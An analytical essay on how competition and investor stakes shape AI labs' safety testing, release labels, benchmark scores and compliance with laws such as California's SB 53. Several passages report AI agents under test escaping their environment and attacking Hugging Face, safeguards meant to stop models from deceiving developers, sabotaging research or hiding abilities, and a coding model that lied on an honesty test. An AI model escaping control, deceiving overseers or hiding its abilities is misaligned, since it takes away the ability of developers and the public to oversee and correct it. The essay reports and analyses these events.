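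Postponing the listing removes one date by which managers might want a successful launch, at least until the first half of 2027, though it doesn't hold back a model. Now that the AGI clause is gone, Microsoft earns money from OpenAI whether or not anyone calls the technology AGI, and its main interest is in OpenAI's continued growth. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft took in $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of its total.

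## Launch dates and shortened safety testing: Bard, GPT-4o and after

Unlike OpenAI, Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so a poor launch can lower its share price the next day. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value on February 8, 2023, two days after Google introduced a chatbot called Bard.

Olson (2023), in *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*, described an advertisement in which a user asked Bard which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. Bard answered, among other things, that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done that years earlier, and Reuters spotted the error.

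Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day, while Microsoft's rose about 3%. Besides the wrong answer, *Alphabet shares dive after Google's chatbot gives incorrect answer* (2023), a Reuters report in The EastAfrican, mentioned a disappointing company event and fears that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, told reporters that Google had been "scrambling" to catch up and had rushed the announcement, according to TechCentral.

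Nobody can say how much of the $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value came from Bard's error and how much from fear that Google was falling behind Microsoft. Investors who sold because of the error wanted Google to check its work, but those who thought it was too slow wanted it to hurry.

Investors also punish companies only for the faults they can see. A reporter can check a claim about a telescope in minutes, but it may take months to discover that a model can help a hacker or tends to agree with suicidal users. A share-price fall like Alphabet's therefore gives managers a good reason to rehearse the demonstration, but much less reason to look for hidden dangers.

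### The GPT-4o launch

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on May 13, 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for checking whether a model could help cause a catastrophe such as a biological attack. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it.

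The Post reported that OpenAI invited employees to a launch party for GPT-4o before the model's safety tests had begun. The tests then took one week. "We basically failed at the process," one of the Post's three sources said.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said that a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". He had seen the problem coming in April and agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests turned up anything alarming. His team also rehearsed and had human evaluators ready in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features for further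 work.

The fallback plan is the best evidence that OpenAI would not have released a model that failed its tests. It also shows how firm the launch date was, since even in the worst case OpenAI planned to change the model and still launch on time. The plan could work only if one week was long enough to find any problem. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time to study the results.

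The one-week figure covers only the preparedness tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 outside testers who worked on versions of the model from early March to late June, starting about ten weeks before the launch and continuing for about six weeks after it. Some of the later testing may have covered the features that OpenAI had held back.

So OpenAI tested GPT-4o for more than a week in total. There is no public evidence that longer preparedness tests would have found a catastrophic danger, and even the employees who objected to the rush had expected the model to pass.

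### Investors or Google?

OpenAI launched GPT-4o one day before Google was due to present its competing Gemini models. A lawsuit over a teenager's death, Raine v. OpenAI, alleges that Sam Altman moved the launch up to May 13 to get ahead of Google, according to PPC Land. The complaint says the new deadline "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported.

People with a financial stake in OpenAI probably had a say in the launch date, because the company's leaders set it and staff commonly held profit units. Altman, however, reportedly had no "true equity".

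It is harder to find a payoff that depended on launching that week. The last staff share sale had closed to employees in January, and the next funding round and share sale came in the autumn, so a June launch would have helped the autumn deals nearly as much.

The parents in the Raine case claim that the decision to launch GPT-4o sent OpenAI's valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide* (2025). But investors didn't value OpenAI at $300 billion until March 2025, after it had released several other models. Launching on May 13, 2024 rather than a few weeks later probably accounted for a small part of the $214 billion increase, unless Google would have won over many customers in the meantime.

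Competition with Google therefore explains the launch date at least as well as investor pressure does, and explains the exact day much better. Even the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would examine whether OpenAI rushed out a dangerous model "to try to win the AI race".

Competitive and financial motives overlap, because investors pay more for a company that stays ahead of its rivals. Internal documents could help separate them. If OpenAI's leaders moved the launch date soon after learning Google's plans, and never mentioned fundraising in their messages, competition would be the better explanation. A bonus for launching by the end of June, or a promise to investors to do so, would suggest a financial motive.

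Records from many launches would be even better evidence. If testing time shrank before funding rounds and staff share sales, even when no rival was about to release anything, financial stakes would be the more likely cause. If it shrank only when a rival was about to launch, financial stakes would probably have had little added effect.

### From months to days

OpenAI told the Post in July 2024 that it would allow more time for testing in future. Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine new models, compared with months previously.

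Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) describes a report that relied on eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, and some of its concerning abilities came to light only after two months. For o3, a newer model, some testers had less than a week. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless".

The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition from companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, they also complained that OpenAI had run some specialized tests for dangerous uses only on older, weaker models, and that it sometimes tested an intermediate version of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI replied that the intermediate versions were almost identical to the final ones and that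 automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Days later, OpenAI made the case for automated testing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It argued that it needed tests that could keep up with more frequent model improvements, some of which no longer required a major new training run. Under the new rules, every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, each with a preset score that signals possible danger. If the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence, slower work follows, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model.

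Automation can make up for lost time, but only if it speeds up the right kind of search. Suppose testers have an 8% chance of finding a particular hidden fault in each week of work (an invented figure). The chance of finding it within t weeks is

1 − 0.92^(a × t)

Here a is the number of times faster automation makes the search.

| Time for testing | Speed of the search | Chance of finding the fault |
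|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | Normal | 89% |
| 1 week | Normal | 8% |
| 1 week | 4 times faster | 28% |
| 1 week | 26 times faster | 89% |

A computer can easily run a model through a fixed list of questions 26 times faster than a person can, but it is much less clear that automation speeds up the search for dangers nobody has thought of. That search may be what took two months with GPT-4.

The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources, and the six months of safety testing for GPT-4 may have been unusually long. But in the replies reported at the time, OpenAI didn't deny that its testing had sped up, and it defended the faster pace.

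### The clause on rivals

The framework that OpenAI published on April 15, 2025, five days after the Financial Times story, also allows the company to respond to a careless rival. It sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A "High" model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing such a model. A "Critical" model could create a new way to cause severe harm, so it needs safeguards even during development.

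Another developer might build or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows it to adjust its own requirements in that area, on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
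- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". OpenAI's clause is somewhat narrower than that, since it lets the company weaken its safeguards but not drop them.

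A reasonable argument for the clause is that safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can already use a rival's unprotected model. Suppose that safeguards on an OpenAI model would normally cut the chance of a major cyberattack from 2% to 0.5%. With the rival's model available, they might cut it only to 1.8%. In the decision rule, Δp falls from 1.5 percentage points to 0.2, while the safeguards cost as much as before. But a second unprotected model can still add to the danger if it is cheaper or more capable than the first.

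OpenAI intends the third condition to prevent a "race to the bottom". The condition probably slows such a race, but it also ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful company with a similarly dangerous model. If that company weakens its safeguards further, OpenAI can weaken its own again and still be more protective.

OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Leaders who expect to gain from a release would therefore judge whether a rival's behavior justifies it. The public announcement is the best check on them, because outsiders could at least challenge their reasons.

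### Models that OpenAI delayed

OpenAI has also delayed releases for safety reasons. In 2025 it planned to release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Altman attributed the first delay, in June, to "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. That delay had no stated connection to safety.

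In July, about a week before the planned launch, Altman announced a second delay to the open-weight model, saying OpenAI needed time for "additional safety tests" (BGR, *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). Aidan Clark, who led research at the company, explained that "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025), meaning that OpenAI could not withdraw the model once people had copies. The company released two open-weight models on August 5, the date of Willison's review, about three weeks later than planned.

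This delay was fairly easy to accept. People can run an open-weight model without paying OpenAI, so waiting three weeks cost the company little revenue, while a mistake would have been permanent. Under the decision rule, even someone with a sizable stake in an early release would favor testing in such a case.

A more expensive delay came in August 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

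OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it described the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

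Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its AI development over safety concerns for the first time. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its framework already committed it to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had suitable safeguards, so a rule that predated the crisis may partly explain the pause. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* stressed that the pause was not a development freeze.

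The August pause is better evidence of restraint than the open-weight delay because it slowed work on models that OpenAI planned to sell. But OpenAI also had financial reasons for caution, since another attack could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers. Anthropic delayed a training run of its own in November.

### Lawsuits as a reason for caution

In the decision rule, a successful lawsuit raises k, the share of the harm that falls on the people who decide.

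Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT. They accuse the company of negligence and of selling a defective product. The defendants in Tech Justice Law Project's *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* include Altman and up to ten investors the family had not yet identified. A judgment against investors could cost them more than they invested. Courts rarely impose such liability, but even a small chance of it would give investors a reason to ask about testing.

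The family faces legal obstacles. A central issue is whether ChatGPT counts as a "product" at all, according to BAM Law's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen’s ChatGPT Use*. In an earlier case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, a judge let most of a family's claims proceed and refused to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

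Many more plaintiffs have since sued OpenAI, including Florida in June 2026 and eight other states on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. Four individuals sued on the same day, with help from an advocacy group that had already filed a dozen complaints.

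California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI said it was working on the problem, which it said "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

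| Suit | What OpenAI has acknowledged | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| Raine, August 2025 | The preparedness tests for GPT-4o took one week, and the timing was tight | Altman moved the date up to beat Google and overruled safety staff, and the product's defects contributed to Adam's death |
| Florida, June 2026 | Nothing on the alleged motive | OpenAI exploited users' data and safety to raise its market value |
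| California, November 2026 | Models under test escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its tests poorly and misled the public about its safeguards |

Florida's Attorney General makes the most direct accusation of a financial motive, citing a rise in OpenAI's valuation from about $17 billion to over $850 billion in less than four years. The rise shows how much OpenAI's owners gained, but it doesn't prove that the prospect of gain led the company to shorten any safety test.

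Not every new complaint adds new evidence. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman rushed GPT-4o because he feared falling behind rivals, but it supports this with an employee's remark about the launch party from the Post's 2024 story. As of August 2025, OpenAI had not directly answered the claims about a rushed launch, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide*. Sworn testimony and internal messages would be much stronger evidence than another complaint repeating the same reporting.

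In the California case, the harm in July came from the testing itself, which also complicates the decision rule's assumption that more testing reduces the chance of harm. If a company tests dangerous abilities in a poorly isolated environment, another week of tests can add to the risk.

The amount California could collect depends on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged conduct, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents during tests. Penalties for 80 violations would total $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. They would total $5 billion if the court found that a million users were misled and counted each as a violation.

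The OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee can stop a release, is one of the defendants, so its directors now have both a duty and a financial reason to be careful.

Lawsuits, however, are slower than market reactions. Alphabet's shareholders reacted to Bard within two days, while the Raines sued 15 months after the GPT-4o launch. In the meantime, OpenAI staff had sold stock to SoftBank. Employees who sell before a lawsuit is filed keep the money, so the threat of a lawsuit most deters people who expect to hold their shares for years.

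Liability can also make a company more secretive. If it expects its test results to end up in court, it has a reason to test more carefully, but also to write less down. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of the 80 or so incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators detailed information about the rest.

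## Model labels that affect scores and safety reporting

A developer can also reduce scrutiny by how it names a model. Words such as "experimental", "preview" and "frontier", or a new version number, can determine which tests the developer runs, which reports it publishes and which laws apply. A similar problem occurred in aviation, where Boeing's choice of name for a piece of flight software affected how much attention regulators gave it.

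A model's label can also have financial consequences. The Polymarket contract on Gemini 3.0 counted an open beta as a release but excluded anything called Gemini 2.5. Under OpenAI's first contract with Microsoft, calling a system AGI would have put it outside Microsoft's license. Investors have no such fixed terms, but they may read a new version number as a new product to sell and "preview" as a sign that most of the revenue will come later.

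In four cases from 2025 and 2026, a model's label affected a published score, a safety report or the safeguards a company thought it had to apply. The companies gained time, publicity or freedom from a rule. The evidence linking these choices to anyone's financial stake is much weaker, and competition or convenience explains most of them at least as well.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, an "experimental" model

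Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card. Gülen (2025) explained in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. The label therefore delayed the safety report while the public could already use the model.

Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, about three weeks after releasing the model. In it, Google described the model as its most advanced for complex tasks, but put off the detailed technical report until the 2.5 series was generally available. Google also said it would publish separate reports on dangerous capabilities at intervals. According to Gülen, experts thought the published information left out key safety details, which made the model's risks hard to assess.

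Critics thought Google had broken promises it made to the White House in 2023 and to other governments. Google called the accusation "inaccurate". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune (2025) that nobody would rush a car or plane to market and "look into the safety aspects later". When British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, of a breach of trust in August 2025, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Gemini 2.5 had undergone "rigorous safety checks", including tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Outsiders couldn't see the test results for three weeks, though the missing model card doesn't mean Google skipped the tests.

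The label was probably truthful in one sense, because Google was still changing the model and had a new version out by early May. But Google used labels inconsistently. Its first card, in April, called the March version a "Preview", and a later edition, in May, renamed it "Experimental (03-25)" to distinguish it from the May version. Users can therefore infer very little about the model's safety from the label.

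Google has a reasonable case for delaying a full report on an unfinished model, since the results may soon be out of date. This is a weaker reason for publishing nothing, because a short model card can give its date and list the unfinished tests, and Google can revise it, as it did in May.

By releasing the model early, Google got users, feedback and publicity sooner. The release could also have paid people who bet "yes" under terms like those of the Gemini 3.0 contract, because a public experimental version would probably count as an open beta, even though Google considered it too early for a full report. A Google employee with such a bet would have had a reason to prefer the quick, lightly documented launch. But the concern Fortune reported was that Google was rushing, and competition with OpenAI is enough to explain the rush.

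### GPT-4.1, "not a frontier model"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card and with no plan to write one. A spokesperson explained that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

"Frontier" usually means the most capable models of the day, and by that definition OpenAI had a fair argument. Two days later it released o3 and o4-mini, which were better at reasoning, and published a card for them. The card reports that neither model reached the High level in any of the three areas of danger OpenAI tracks, so OpenAI evidently thought a card could be worthwhile for a model below its danger thresholds.

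GPT-4.1 was also better in some ways than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already documented at length. OpenAI reported in its launch post that human graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. A customer who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 would have had a model that was better at programming but came with less safety information.

Some safety scores for GPT-4.1 appeared when OpenAI later brought the model to ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.23 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), which was worse than o3 and even the small GPT-4o-mini. It did much better on jailbreaks written by people, scoring 0.96. These results would have been useful to businesses choosing a model in April.

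OpenAI saved the work of preparing a card and avoided some questions about its contents, both modest benefits for a company of its size. Employees with shares would gain slightly from a cheaper launch, as they would from any other saving, and OpenAI cited only the model's category in its explanation. It seems to have used the label more for convenience than in response to a particular financial stake.

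### Llama 4's "experimental" leaderboard entry

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in April 2025. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard, which put Meta in second place. The downloadable version was different and ranked 32nd after LMArena added it, according to The Decoder (2025).

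LMArena complained that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the entry to appeal to human voters. LMArena promised new rules and released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* reports that Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants".

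The 32nd place may make the released model look worse than it was. The Decoder warned that the differences between scores are often marginal. The released Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models at launch on an index that combines many tests, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, so it was a respectable model even though people apparently didn't especially like chatting with it.

The customized version's high score made Meta's launch much more impressive. Meta's shareholders could have benefited, as could anyone with a bet on the leaderboard, because some contracts settle on LMArena scores. But Meta's explanation and LMArena's complaint are about the customized version, not anyone's finances. Competition with other developers was reason enough for Meta to want a high score.

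### How private testing raises a score

LMArena lets some developers test models privately and publish only the results they like. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues analyzed data on about 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Meta had 27 private entries on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 private entries between January and March, and the academic laboratories had none.

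On a scale like LMArena's, the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

where A and B are the two models' scores. A 100-point lead means that A wins about 64% of the time, and a 17-point lead means about 52%. Small differences in quality can therefore move a model several places.

Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so an entry may score well partly through luck. A developer that enters several versions and publishes only the best result is likely to publish a score raised by luck. The expected gain grows with the number of versions entered.

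The table shows how large the gain could be if luck typically moves a score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), which is close to the uncertainty Singh and colleagues reported. The last column is also based on the assumption that the versions typically differ in real quality by 20 points, an invented figure.

| Versions tested | Expected gain if all are identical | Expected gain if they differ |
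|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 13 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 34 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 45 points |

The whole gain is luck when the versions are identical, but on these assumptions about four-fifths of it is real when they differ, because the developer has found a version that voters prefer. Customers benefit only if the developer releases that same version, and Meta did not do so.

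Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Each experiment used only one pair, and the uncertainty was about 20 points or more either way, so neither gives a precise estimate of the usual advantage. The test with identical copies does show that a developer can gain several places without improving the model.

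The paper is less clear about larger numbers of entries, reporting a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. The direction of the effect follows from the mathematics, but its size depends heavily on how much the versions differ.

Private testing also gives developers more of the public's questions to train on, which can raise a model's leaderboard score. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

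Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on LMArena and believed that the site was showing its models to too few voters. They disclosed this, and others could easily repeat their experiment with identical copies. They accepted that private testing has legitimate uses, but wanted LMArena to publish every score and limit the number of private entries, for example to three at a time.

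### When a label misleads

Meta's announcement accurately called its leaderboard entry experimental, but the label still misled people because they use leaderboards to judge products, and nobody could get the version with that score. Google's experimental model, by contrast, was already in public use, but Google treated the label as a reason to delay information that users already needed.

A truthful label for an unfinished product identifies what is unfinished, such as a missing safety test or a feature that may change. The label applies to the company's performance claims as well as its duties, so if a model is too provisional for a safety report, its benchmark scores are provisional too. OpenAI's use of intermediate versions in some safety tests raised a problem similar to Meta's.

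The clearest sign of a financial motive would be a change of label, with no change in the model, shortly before a payment or bet that depended on the label. A label that only helps the company's launch is much weaker evidence, because a company with no outside investors would also like good publicity and less paperwork.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "High"

OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first that the company treated as High for cybersecurity, a label that increased OpenAI's obligations. The model had passed the company's thresholds on tests involving professional hacking puzzles, attacks on real web applications and attacks on a simulated network.

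OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company applied the "High" label as a precaution, because it was not certain the model had all the abilities the label implies but could not rule them out. Under the label, OpenAI monitored conversations automatically and required people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defense.

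The dispute was about another set of safeguards, which protect against the model itself deceiving its developers, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required these safeguards for any model labeled High for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so violating the framework could also violate the law.

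OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the Midas Project had misread it. OpenAI said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when a model was High for cybersecurity and also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that proxy tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

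Even on OpenAI's reading, the company applied different standards of proof to the two halves of its rule. It labeled the model High because it could not rule out dangerous hacking abilities. But it had no robust test for long-range autonomy either, yet it treated that lack of evidence as a reason not to add safeguards. Had it been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the safeguards.

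Some evidence in OpenAI's own card also favored caution. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested the model and saw it find new results after tens of hours on difficult hacking tasks. Experts were supervising the work, so this does not prove autonomy. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months and saw signs that the models had a low tendency to misbehave, but it acknowledged that the monitoring could not prevent harm because it reviewed actions only afterward.

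OpenAI could sell the model without first building stronger safeguards. Nolan described the release as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding, which points to competition with companies such as Anthropic. The Midas Project complained about compliance, and no link to a bonus, a share sale or a bet emerged from the public dispute.

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that the office announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, but the caption of the attorney general's complaint cited laws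 on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

A fine would be a weak deterrent in any case, because SB 53 caps it at $1 million per violation. A company that sells $50 billion of services a year (the same invented figure as before) takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Losing the first case under the law would probably hurt the company much more through damage to its reputation than through the fine.

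### What the laws cover

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all rely on the amount of computing used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. This makes it harder for a company to avoid the law by giving a model a modest name.

| Law | Models covered | Who has the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
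| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Models above the same computing threshold | Developers above the same revenue line |
| EU AI Act, whose rules for these models began to apply in August 2025 | General-purpose models, with a presumption of "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations | Providers of models with systemic risk, whatever their revenue |

In California, only developers above the revenue threshold must publish a safety framework (Fortune, 2026). Smaller developers of covered models must still publish basic information about them. New York's legislature passed a bill that also considered training cost and covered some smaller models trained on a larger model's output. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

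A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. An invented model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need

6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU would presume that this model carries systemic risk, but the model would fall just short of the threshold in California's SB 53. That law also counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the developer used another 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations on those, the total would reach 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply.

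Under these laws, OpenAI could not exempt a model like GPT-4.1 by saying that it was not a frontier model. If the computing used to train it passed the threshold, the model would be covered even if OpenAI had a better one. But outsiders rarely know how much computing a company used, so they often can't check whether a model is covered.

The thresholds also measure the computing power used to train a model, not how dangerous it is. A developer that finds a more efficient training method may build an equally capable model without reaching the threshold. The EU partly guards against this by letting the European Commission also designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides.

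### Where companies can still choose

Under SB 53, offering a model to outsiders counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google would have had trouble using that exception for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use for their own work. But a developer that gave an "experimental" model to 2,000 paying customers and asked for their comments might call that evaluation, even though most of the customers would say they were just using the product.

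Developers have more discretion over version numbers. California requires a new report for a new covered model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and the developer first judges what is substantial. Google's safety framework has a similar test, which Gallagher examined for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier safety evaluations applied. It also said it had run further tests before the launch. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think users had already been using the new model. That is plausible but unproven,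 because a mode that spends longer on each problem can score much higher with the same underlying model.

A company can also use a model's stated purpose to exempt it from a safety limit. Elon Musk's company xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher objected that a dishonest model may be more dangerous as a coding agent, because it can take actions as well as answer questions.

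Developers also choose which document the law will hold them to. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which Gallagher considered much thinner than its voluntary safety policy. OpenAI published its own compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. Its contents page lists risk tiers for cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

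OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning either model a tier in any of those areas, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had also omitted the tiers from the GPT-5.6 preview. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53. OpenAI did assess the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it labeled Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. But that framework has no category for loss of control, which became a more urgent concern after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and described the new document as explaining how its existing practices fit the law.

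After the attack in July, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that an internal OpenAI model appeared to have already met the definition of the Critical label. If so, the framework required stronger safeguards before OpenAI continued development. A developer that waits for more evidence before using such a label can keep developing the model in the meantime.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, wrote in a passage that Gallagher quotes that the policy created "enormous" pressure to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities. Finding a dangerous capability could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept going. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. His account is the most direct evidence in these disputes that commercial interests bear on safety labels, but it concerns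 the company's competitive position, not the payoff from an employee's shares or a bet.

Gallagher would take the definitions away from the companies. She points to financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to set good technical standards, and that SB 53's flexibility is a strength. His objection is stronger against rules about how safe a model must be than against a rule about when two versions count as the same model. An outside body could write that second kind of rule without predicting what the next model will be able to do.

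## Anthropic's share listing and its delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. The share price rose 16% that day. If investors regularly paid more for companies that took such precautions, founders and employees who own shares would have a financial reason to be careful. But one day of trading is weak evidence that investors do this, and the rise had several other plausible causes.

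### The first seven days of trading

In June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sent regulators a confidential draft of its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. It filed the public version on October 26. On November 10 it proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), and the shares eventually sold at $83. The IPO raised $81 billion, the most on record, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

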